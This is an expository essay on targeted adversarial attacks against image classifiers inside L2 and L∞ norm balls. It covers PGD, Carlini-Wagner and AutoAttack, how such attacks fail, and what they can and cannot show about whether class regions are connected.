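# Targeted adversarial examples within a norm ball, and what their perturbation budget lets them show about class regions

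## Class regions and what it means for them to be connected

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that wrong label in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples, and most research since that discovery has treated them as a security problem.

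A smaller line of work uses adversarial examples to learn about the classifier itself. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the network labels it "goose", though a person still sees a dog. One can ask whether the altered photograph lies in the same connected piece of the "goose" inputs as real photographs of geese, or in a separate piece.

### An image as a point

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, describes the image as a block of whole numbers from 0 to 255 and then flattens the block into one list. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A list of d numbers gives the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so every image of a given size is a point in the same space, and changing one colour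 value of one pixel moves the point along one axis.

The input space of an image classifier has many dimensions. Standard networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) contrasts this input size, used by ResNet50 and VGG19, with the 3,072 values of an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 thumbnails.

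Most points in image space look like television static. The classifier still assigns each of them a class, because it cannot reject an input. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show four images that one network labels "puma", one of which is slightly altered random noise.

### From scores to a label

For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all,

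p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_N)),

where z_i is the logit of class i and N is the number of classes. The results are positive and add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, and this chapter of the subject also calls the probability of a class the network's *confidence* in it.

The lecture works through a case with three classes, which appears below as input A. Inputs B and C are hypothetical variations on it.

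| Input | Logits (cat, car, frog) | Probabilities (cat, car, frog) | Label | Is "car" at 0.8 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 5.1, −1.7 | 0.13, 0.87, 0.00 | car | yes |
| B | 3.2, 3.4, 3.0 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | car | no |
| C | 3.5, 3.4, 3.0 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | cat | no |

The label changes between B and C, where the confidence in "car" falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, but not between A and B, where the confidence falls by more than half.

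The *class region* of a class, also called its decision region or classification region, is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that label. Inputs A and B both lie in the class region of "car". The *superlevel set* of a class at a threshold p is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives that class a probability of at least p. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition throughout. At the threshold 0.8, the superlevel set of "car" contains A but not B.

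The relation between the superlevel set and the class region depends on the threshold p. If p is above one half, the superlevel set lies inside the class region, because no other class can be as probable. The most probable of N classes must have a probability of at least 1/N, which is 0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An input can therefore be labelled "goose" when the network's confidence in "goose" is barely above 0.001, but not when it is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and one half, the confidence alone does not determine the label.

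Balasubramanian and colleagues track confidence as they move from one image to another, whereas Fawzi and colleagues check only the label. We can picture the probability of "goose" as the height of a landscape with two summits and a saddle between them at 0.6. The ground above 0.9 forms two separate regions, but the ground above 0.55 forms one. Along a path over the saddle, the label stays "goose" while confidence falls to 0.6 and recovers, so a constant label and a dip in confidence are consistent findings.

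### Distance and the norm ball

"Altered slightly" needs a number. The usual practice is to subtract the original image from the altered one, value by value, and to measure the size of the resulting list of differences v with a *norm*. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(v_1² + … + v_d²). It can stay small when many values change by a little.
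- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max(|v_1|, …, |v_d|). Carlini and Wagner describe it as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels use it.

Neither norm matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is better. A *norm ball* of radius ε around an image is the set of inputs within distance ε of it in the stated norm. If an attack must stay within this ball, ε is its *perturbation budget*.

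In a plane, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. The square's sides are at distance ε from the centre, but its corners are further away, at ε√2. The same holds in d dimensions, where a corner is a point at which every value has changed by the full ε:

√(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

In d dimensions, the smallest L2 ball that contains an L∞ ball of radius ε has radius ε√d. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses this rule to convert robustness guarantees from one norm to the other. For CIFAR-10, an L∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.435. On an ImageNet photograph, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The corners of that ball are at an L2 distance of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, from the original photograph.

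An image at a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.03) is at an L2 distance of about 12.2 from the original image. The two budgets can be compared by spreading the L2 distance over the image's values. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) divides ε², for an L2 budget ε, by the number of dimensions, which gives the mean square change per value. For an L2 budget of 12.2, this is about (8/255)², the square of the L∞ budget.

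The two balls are still very different. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, for instance by turning 49 black pixels white and leaving the other 50,127 alone. The L∞ budget forbids this. Shrinking the L2 ball until the two have equal volume does not make them similar either. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, prove that the fraction of volume two such balls share tends to zero as the dimension grows. Their upper bound on this fraction is 98 percent in two dimensions and 10^−28946 at ImageNet's size. The overlap is so small because a point drawn at random from the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 lies almost exactly ε√(d/3), or 7.0, from the centre in L2 distance, while the L2 ball of the same volume has a radius of only about 5.9. A result about one norm ball therefore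 needs to be checked before it is applied to the other.

### Kinds of connectedness

A *path* between two inputs is a continuous route from one to the other through the space of images. A set is *path-connected* if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays inside the set. A horseshoe shape is path-connected because a path can follow the curve from one end to the other. A set made up of two discs with a gap between them is not path-connected, because any path from one disc to the other has to cross the gap.

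The simplest path is the *straight-line path*, which consists of the weighted averages of two inputs,

λx_1 + (1 − λ)x_2, for λ from 0 to 1.

For photographs, this is a cross-fade. At λ = ½, each pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels in the two originals, and the image looks like a double exposure.

A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between every two of its points, as a disc does. A weaker property is to be *star-like*, which requires only one point from which the straight line to every other point stays in the set. A plus sign is star-like because its centre is such a point, but it is not convex, because the line between the tips of its upper and right arms leaves the set. Every convex set is star-like, and every star-like set is path-connected, since one can travel between any two points by going straight to the centre and straight out again. A path-connected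 set need not be star-like. The horseshoe is path-connected, but it has no point from which the straight line to every other point stays in the set.

**A set can be path-connected even if the straight line between two of its points leaves it.** In the horseshoe, for example, the line between the two ends crosses the gap. Fawzi and colleagues found the same in a real network, CaffeNet. They took two ImageNet photographs that CaffeNet gave the same label and drew the cross-section of the image space along the line between them. The straight line crossed four other class regions, but a path with a few bends stayed inside the photographs' own class region. A straight line that leaves the region is therefore weak evidence that two inputs lie in different pieces. As the plus sign shows, the line can leave even a star-like region unless one of the two inputs is the centre.

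Path-connectedness is generally a stricter condition than connectedness, but the two are equivalent for class regions under a common continuity assumption. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) counts an input as part of a class region only if that class scores strictly higher than all others. If the network's outputs vary continuously with the input, this definition makes the region an open set, meaning that it contains a small ball around each of its points. In ordinary space, every connected open set is also path-connected.

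A set is *simply connected* if it is path-connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A disc is simply connected, but a flat ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, point out that a path between two images that stays within a class region shows that they are in the same connected piece, but not whether that piece has holes.

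Whether a region is connected can also depend on where paths are allowed to go. Araujo and colleagues define the input space as the cube in which every value lies between 0 and 1. Fawzi and colleagues work in the whole of d-dimensional space, and Swaminathan and Akgün likewise allow arrays of numbers that no screen could display. The choice makes no difference for straight-line paths between two photographs, because the cube is convex. But a bent path may leave the cube, so a region could in principle be in one piece in the whole space and in two pieces within the cube.

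### The question about the dog and the goose

Let x be a photograph of a dog, x′ an input inside the norm ball around x that the classifier labels "goose", and g a real photograph of a goose that the classifier labels correctly. Stated exactly, the opening question is whether there is a path from x′ to g that stays in the class region of "goose".

One such path shows that the pair is connected. If g is also connected to other goose images, then so is the other image in the pair, since paths can be joined end to end. Showing that two images are not connected is much harder, because it requires ruling out every possible path through a space of 150,528 dimensions.

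The perturbation budget limits where x′ may lie, but not the path from x′ to g. If the dog and the goose differ by a root-mean-square 0.3 per value, they are about 116 apart in L2 distance, whereas the attack's L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 12.2. Nearly all of any path from x′ to g therefore runs outside the norm ball, through inputs that the attack never examined. Two patches of "goose" that look separate inside the ball may also connect outside it.

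Several groups have tested whether class regions are connected in trained networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues examined the straight line between the attacked image and a real member of the target class, and Fawzi and colleagues searched for bent paths. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, studied an image of a revolver that a network had come to label "golf ball". All of them start from the local fact that the target's class region comes within ε of some unrelated photograph. Swaminathan and Akgün stress that this does not imply the region is disconnected. The part of the "goose" region near a photograph of a dog may be separate from the part that contains photographs of geese, or it may be the end of a long extension of that part.

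## How a targeted attack inside a norm ball is set up and solved

To find an altered dog photograph that a network labels "goose", an attacker searches the norm ball around the original photograph x. The search is an optimisation problem:

minimise CE(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The classifier is f, the target class is t (here "goose"), and δ is the perturbation, a list with one change for each of the image's d values. CE is the *cross-entropy* toward the target, −ln p_t, where p_t is the network's confidence in the target class. It is 0 when p_t is 1 and grows without limit as p_t approaches 0. The first constraint keeps x + δ inside the norm ball. The second keeps it a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Training lowers a similar loss by adjusting the network's weights, but an attack adjusts only the image.

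Each value in a stored image must be one of 256 levels, which is stricter than the second constraint. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round the values afterwards. If rounding makes the attack fail, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in their experiments.

A targeted attack minimizes the cross-entropy loss as a proxy for getting the model to predict the target label. This loss depends only on the target's probability. With N classes, the target is certain to be the predicted label if its probability is above 1/2, and certain not to be if it is below 1/N. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a loss between 0.693 and 6.9 therefore doesn't determine whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose the target is "car". An input with probabilities of 0.40 for "car" and 0.33 for "cat" has a loss of 0.92, and the attack has succeeded.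 An input with 0.45 for "car" and 0.50 for "cat" has a lower loss, 0.80, but the attack has failed.

An *untargeted* attack has no target class t. It maximises CE(f(x + δ), y), where y is the true class, and succeeds if the model assigns any label other than y. Starting from an image of a dog, it may well end at another breed of dog. Carlini and Wagner regard it as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every class and keeping the closest result. It reaches the "goose" region only by chance, so studying that region requires a targeted attack.

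### A case with an exact solution

Take a classifier with two classes and only two input values, x₁ and x₂. Let the target's logit minus the source class's logit be

gap = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10.

The classifier outputs the target class when the gap is positive. With two classes, the softmax probability of the target is p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−gap)). The attack starts at the origin, where the gap is −10, the target probability is about 0.00005 and the loss is about 10. For now, x₁ and x₂ may take any value.

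Of all steps of L2 length ε, the one in the direction (3, 4) raises the gap the most. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so this step raises the gap by 5ε. The best point for a budget ε is therefore ε × (0.6, 0.8), where the gap is 5ε − 10.

| L2 budget | Best point | Gap | Target probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | +5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

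The L2 distance to the boundary is the size of the starting gap divided by the length of the gradient, 10/5 = 2. At a budget of 1, the attack fails because the ball contains no point of the target class. At 2 the ball just touches the boundary, and at 3 it extends well inside the target's region. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves the same distance rule for linear classifiers with any number of classes.

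With an L∞ budget, each value can change by up to ε independently. The attack raises both by the full ε, which raises the gap by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The L∞ distance to the boundary is therefore 10/7, or about 1.43. The attack reaches the boundary at (1.43, 1.43), while the L2 attack reaches it at (1.2, 1.6).

**In this linear case, the minimiser always lies on the surface of the ball.** The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p_t) × (3, 4), which is never zero because p_t is always below 1. From any point inside the ball, a small enough move along (3, 4) stays in the ball and lowers the loss, so no interior point is the minimum. The loss keeps falling in this direction even after the attack has succeeded. At a budget of 3, the minimiser lies one unit past the class boundary, although a change of just over 2 would have been enough to cross it.

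Requiring a valid image can make a targeted attack impossible at any budget. If x₁ and x₂ must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, at (1, 1), so no valid input belongs to the target class.

A deep network can be nearly linear over short distances. For each of the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from the image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. If the gradient of the loss vanishes nowhere in the ball, the argument above applies to a network too, and the minimiser lies on the surface, but this is not guaranteed for a large ball.

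### Smallest change, penalised change, fixed budget

The original targeted attack did not fix a budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image with a chosen label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where f(x + δ) stands for the label. This is a *minimum-norm attack*. Its answer is the smallest budget at which a fixed-budget attack can succeed, which is 2 in the example.

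The condition on the label is hard to handle, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives a search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + CE(f(x + δ), t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The weight c controls how heavily the objective penalizes a larger change. If c is too high, the optimum is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too low, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the value of c that gives the closest image with the target label. Because c multiplies the size of the change, this is the largest c that still succeeds, although they describe it as the minimum. They add that the method would be exact for a convex loss but is approximate for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

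Every solution of the penalised problem also solves a fixed-budget problem. Suppose the penalised attack returns a perturbation of length 1.7. If another perturbation of length 1.7 or less had a lower loss, its penalised total would also be lower, and the attack would have returned it instead. The returned perturbation therefore has the lowest loss possible within a budget of 1.7. The converse needs convexity, which a network's loss generally lacks, so there may be budgets that no value of c produces.

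In the linear example, the L2 solutions for budgets of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to weights of 4.97, 2.50 and 0.03. Budgets from 0 to 1 all correspond to weights between 4.97 and 5.00. A small error in the weight can therefore change the result a lot, which is one practical reason to fix the budget directly.

### What Carlini and Wagner minimised

Balasubramanian and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner for the fixed-budget cross-entropy attack. That is not quite what Carlini and Wagner did. Their attack penalises the perturbation, with the constant moved to the other term:

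minimise ‖δ‖ + c · F(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

For the L2 attack they square the norm. They also tried seven choices of F, and cross-entropy came out badly. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average L2 change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the objective that they preferred. (They call it the worst of the seven, though three of the others failed on many images.) The preferred objective is a *margin loss*, which compares logits directly:

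F(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ).

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the non-target classes. With κ = 0, the loss falls as the target's logit approaches that value and stays at zero once the target's logit reaches it. With a positive κ, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident result.

They attribute the difference to the constant c. They measured an average gradient of about 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) near the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the attack moving is therefore about a million times too large near the adversarial example, where the search becomes greedy and reduces the loss with little regard for the size of the change. This explanation fits a loss built on p_t itself better than it fits cross-entropy, because in exact arithmetic the logarithm makes cross-entropy steep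 where p_t is small.

The linear example shows a simpler advantage of the margin loss. If c again multiplies the size of the change, the total along the direction (3, 4) is c × length + max(10 − 5 × length, 0). For any c between 0 and 5, the minimum is exactly at the boundary, at a length of 2, whereas with cross-entropy the stopping point depends on c.

Neither point counts against cross-entropy in the fixed-budget form, which has no c to tune. In the two-class example, both losses fall as the gap rises, so they have the same minimiser at a budget of 2 or less. At larger budgets, the margin loss with κ = 0 is flat past the boundary, so every point there minimises it.

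The formulation affects which part of a class region the attack finds. A minimum-norm attack, or a margin attack with κ = 0, returns a point at the edge of the region, where the target class is almost tied with another. A fixed-budget cross-entropy attack returns the point with the highest target-class confidence it can find in the ball. Two researchers who successfully attack the same photograph with different formulations could therefore test connectivity from quite different starting points.

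For L∞, Carlini and Wagner found that penalising the norm itself works very poorly. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so a step that shrinks one value can let another grow, and the search oscillates. They instead penalised every change above a threshold τ and lowered τ by 10% each time all the changes fell below it. This is close to solving a series of fixed-budget problems, each with a smaller ball.

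### Matching an image instead of a label

Sabour and colleagues proposed a variant in 2015 that replaces the target class with a target image. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its *activations* or features. The attack picks a layer L and solves

minimise ‖f_L(x + δ) − f_L(g)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f_L gives the activations at layer L and g is a real photograph of a goose. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the version with a squared distance and an L∞ budget, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) adds that Sabour and colleagues solved it with box-constrained L-BFGS, the algorithm that Szegedy and colleagues had used. The method needs no target label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The review also mentions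 a check by Sabour and colleagues, who converted the activations of the altered images back into pictures and found that these resembled the target images.

Balasubramanian and colleagues note that attackers often choose to match the inputs to the network's final layer. The label depends only on these inputs, so matching them exactly would give the altered dog image the same logits and confidence as the goose photograph. An approximate match usually changes the label but isn't guaranteed to.

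Feature matching makes the altered image similar, inside the network, to one particular member of the target class. It therefore suits a connectivity test, which also needs a pair of images, but it puts no condition on the images between the two.

### Projected gradient descent

Random search is a poor way to solve any of these problems. On two small MNIST networks, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced accuracy on the attacked images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on either network. An attack needs a direction in which to change the image, and the gradient of the loss provides one.

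The standard method for a fixed budget is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It requires access to the network's weights and repeats a short loop:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the norm ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of CE(f(x + δ), t) with respect to the image, which gives the effect of each value on the loss.
3. Take a step of size α against the gradient. For an L2 budget, scale the gradient to length α. For an L∞ budget, use only its signs, so that every value moves by α up or down.
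4. Project back onto the ball. For L∞, cut any change larger than ε back to ε. For L2, if δ is longer than ε, multiply the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 2.

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 can't push the image out of the ball. The original photograph's values already lie in that range, so moving an out-of-range value back to 0 or 1 brings it closer to its original value.

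With a step size of 0.5 and an L2 budget of 2, the search in the linear example moves from the origin to (0.3, 0.4), then (0.6, 0.8), (0.9, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.6). The fifth step would reach (1.5, 2.0), which has length 2.5, so projection scales it by 2/2.5 back to (1.2, 1.6), where the search stays. An untargeted attack uses the same loop but steps along the gradient of the true class's loss. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version, in which α equals ε. For the L∞ problem in the example, that single step is optimal.

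On a real network the outcome depends on the starting point, so attackers run the loop several times from random points and keep the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a typical set-up for an untargeted L∞ evaluation, with 20 iterations, a step size of a quarter of the budget and three random restarts.

### How a search fails when a solution exists

Anyone can verify a successful PGD attack by checking the label of x + δ and measuring δ. If PGD fails, either the ball contains no point of the target class or the search missed one. In the example with a budget of 1, exact algebra shows that the ball contains no such point, but a failed attack on a deep network can't show this.

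*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a clear case of the second kind, in attacks on a ResNet-20 network with an L∞ budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel value change to any other. Every possible image is then in the ball, so an attack should always succeed, and the budget can't explain a failure. Yet the iterative attacks using cross-entropy, including PGD, left some images correctly classified, up to 16 percent for one attack on one version of the network.

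One cause is a vanishing gradient. In Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy appears as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i.

If the network is almost certain of the true class, then p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and all the terms of the gradient are close to zero. PGD can still use a small gradient, since it rescales it or keeps only its signs, but not one that the computer has rounded to exactly zero. For example, multiplying both logits in the linear example by 20 leaves the label of every point the same and the boundary still 2 away, but the gap at the origin becomes −200. The target probability, e^(−200), is too small for a 32-bit number and is rounded to 0. An untargeted attack then has no gradient and never leaves the origin.

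A targeted attack has a more useful gradient at the start. Its loss gradient has the same form with t in place of y, and since p_t is near 0, the factor on the target's logit is close to −1. However, the program loses this gradient if it calculates the probabilities first, rounds p_t to 0 and only then takes the logarithm.

Carlini and Wagner met this problem with *defensive distillation*, a training method meant to protect networks. It raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Earlier attacks failed on the distilled networks because the gradients they used rounded to zero. An attack on the logits still succeeded on every image, which showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples.

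In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse numerical errors in the gradient separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed. They attribute the errors both to numbers that become zero and to ordinary rounding, which distorts the gradients that remain. They divide the logits by the difference between the two largest, then multiply by a constant chosen to keep the error small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks that used this scaling were stronger than those that used plain cross-entropy or the margin loss.

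PGD can also stop in a *local minimum*, a point with a lower loss than its surroundings but not the lowest in the ball. A region classified as "goose" may lie behind a ridge of higher loss, and a search that only goes downhill won't cross it. Random restarts help if one lands on the right side, but a handful of them covers very little of a ball in 150,528 dimensions.

An attack can also fail when the optimisation works, because the loss can favour the wrong image. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the first, the true class has fallen to 30 percent but still leads, because the other nine classes share the rest. In the second, a rival class leads with 57 percent and the true class has 35. An untargeted attack picks the first because its loss is higher, and so fails. Liu and colleagues compared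 PGD with other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found such failures on 1.5 to 3 percent of images. The "car" example at the start of this section shows the same kind of failure in a targeted attack.

### How evaluators reduce these failures

The standard response is to run several different attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four: an untargeted PGD variant with cross-entropy loss, a targeted PGD variant with another loss, a targeted minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on both AutoAttack and RobustBench, the public ranking built on it.

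Ordinary PGD keeps its step size fixed, and Croce and Hein show that its loss soon levels off. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each step also keeps some of the direction of the previous one.

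For the targeted runs, Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio*. In the form that an attack maximises, it is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2),

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the largest, third largest and fourth largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 20 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by 20 and changes nothing, so the trick that defeated cross-entropy in the linear example has no effect.

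The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks on 43 models by *robust accuracy*, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.8 percent under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.0 percent under APGD. With the untargeted form of the new loss, APGD lowered it to 48.5 percent. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 defences, and that the drop was more than 30 percentage points for eight of them.

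These figures don't show whether a network's "goose" region comes near a particular dog image, because AutoAttack uses targeted runs only to find some wrong label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) stresses that the accuracies on RobustBench refer to untargeted attacks. For each image, AutoAttack also targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest confidence, out of 999 on ImageNet.

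Those nine classes are not always the nearest. In the linear case, a class's distance is its logit gap divided by the length of the gradient. A class that trails by 10 with a gradient of length 5 is at a distance of 2, while one that trails by 4 with a gradient of length 1 is at a distance of 4. Melamed and colleagues compute this ratio for the top 100 classes and run targeted APGD on the nine with the smallest ratios. They show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed and their method succeeded, reaching classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. A low starting confidence in "goose" is therefore weak evidence that the "goose" region is far away.

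In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) return to the minimum-norm formulation. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, and the ranking of two models can change with the budget. A minimum-norm attack covers all budgets by finding, for each image, the distance to an adversarial example. This distance is an upper bound on the minimum, since a better search might find a closer adversarial example. Scionis and colleagues converted APGD into a minimum-norm attack by shrinking the ball after each success and enlarging it after each failure. They added it to a pool of other attacks and chose the combination that worked best for a given amount of computing. On 13 models they had not used for this choice, their largest L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12, and their largest L∞ combination did so on 10.

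Here too, any wrong label counts as a success, and a target class only guides the search. Under the L∞ norm, the largest combination uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes through the network on random restarts and only 100 on a targeted run. That split may be sensible for finding the nearest mistake of any kind, but it is weak evidence about how best to search for one chosen class. An attacker searching for one class has to keep the target fixed in every run and count only the target label as a success.

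## The case that targeted attacks alone cannot map a class region

A successful targeted attack returns a single input, such as an altered dog photograph that the network labels "goose". A thousand such attacks yield a thousand points in the "goose" region. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that these points do not reveal the region's structure, because the attack keeps each point close to its original photograph and the simplest way of connecting the points to real goose photographs fails.

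### The straight-line experiment

Balasubramanian and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ordinary ImageNet training. They took 1,000 pairs of images, x₁ and x₂, from different classes. For each pair, they attacked x₁ toward the class of x₂ and measured the network's confidence in that class along the straight line from x₂ to the attacked x₁. They plotted the median confidence over all pairs at each position on the line.

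The median confidence is high at both ends, where the inputs are a real member of the class and a successful attack, but it falls sharply to near zero between them. In individual pairs, confidence often drops abruptly and erratically, and stays near zero for a sizeable stretch.

A median near zero means that confidence is almost zero for at least half of the pairs at that position. Confidence could still stay high all the way for a minority of pairs. The drops must also overlap, because the median would stay high everywhere if each pair had a narrow dip in a different place.

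Confidence this low almost always means the label has changed too. An input with a confidence of 0.01 in "goose" can keep that label only if at least 99 other classes share the remaining 0.99, with none above 0.01.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also define the feature-matching attack for this experiment, but they describe a single outcome for standard targeted attacks and give no separate figures for the feature-matching variant.

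The valley requires the network to be non-linear along the line. If the logits were linear in the input, a class with the highest logit at both ends would also have the highest logit everywhere between them. If the features were linear and matched exactly at both ends, they would not change along the line. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit was almost linear between an image and its adversarial example, but that line is far shorter than the line to a real goose, so the logit need not be almost linear along the longer one.

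The paper gives no norm, budget, step size or number of steps for this attack. The detailed settings in its appendix are for its own algorithm. The 4/255 radius it gives for ImageNet is the one other researchers used to train the robust models, and a 100-step PGD attack appears only in a comparison of running times. Readers therefore can't tell how large a perturbation produced the valley, or whether a larger one would have made it shallower.

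### Short reach and a broken line

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks are "standalone insufficient" for studying the structure of a network's high-confidence sets. They give two independent reasons.

One reason is that the perturbation is norm-limited, so an attack on x₁ can only return inputs within ε of x₁, however good the optimiser or the loss. Even if confidence stayed high along the whole line to x₂, the attack would have supplied only one end of it, and the researcher would have had to supply x₂ and the path.

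The other reason is the valley. Without a high-confidence line between the attacked image and the real one, the experiment doesn't show that they lie in the same piece of the region. It also doesn't show that they lie in different pieces, because a bent path may still join them. The paper's section heading, which refers to the "disconnected nature" of standard attacks, goes further than the experiment supports. The budget, the attack's objective and the choice of path could each explain the drop in confidence, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

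The paper also gives a geometric argument. Attacks mostly follow the gradient, the direction in which confidence changes fastest. Small moves that leave confidence unchanged are perpendicular to the gradient, and in d dimensions there are d − 1 independent perpendicular directions. Attacks are therefore well suited to reaching a high-confidence set but not to moving through it. The paper's algorithm, which has no fixed budget, mainly moves in the perpendicular directions and adds small attack steps to keep confidence high.

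That algorithm finds images joined to a real photograph by high-confidence lines, which the paper describes as a star-like structure. If x₂ were the centre of a star-like set containing every high-confidence input of its class, the line from x₂ to the attacked x₁ would have no valley, but for at least half of the pairs it has one. The star can therefore be only part of the high-confidence set, and the paper accordingly calls it a "substructure".

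### What a search inside a ball can prove

A successful attack with perturbation δ proves that the target region comes within ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of x. A fixed-budget attack tends to use its whole budget, so the nearest point of the region may be much closer than ‖δ‖. The success also gives no estimate of how much of the ball belongs to the target class.

A failed attack alone does not prove that the ball contains no input of the target class. That requires a *certificate*, a proof that covers every input in the ball. The linear example included one. In the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin, neither input value can exceed 1, so the target class trails the source class by at least 3 and the ball contains no input of the target class.

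For deep networks, programs called verifiers search for such bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. When the final bound is too loose to be conclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

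The competition scores tools by the same logic. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it, since the organisers can check it by running the network.

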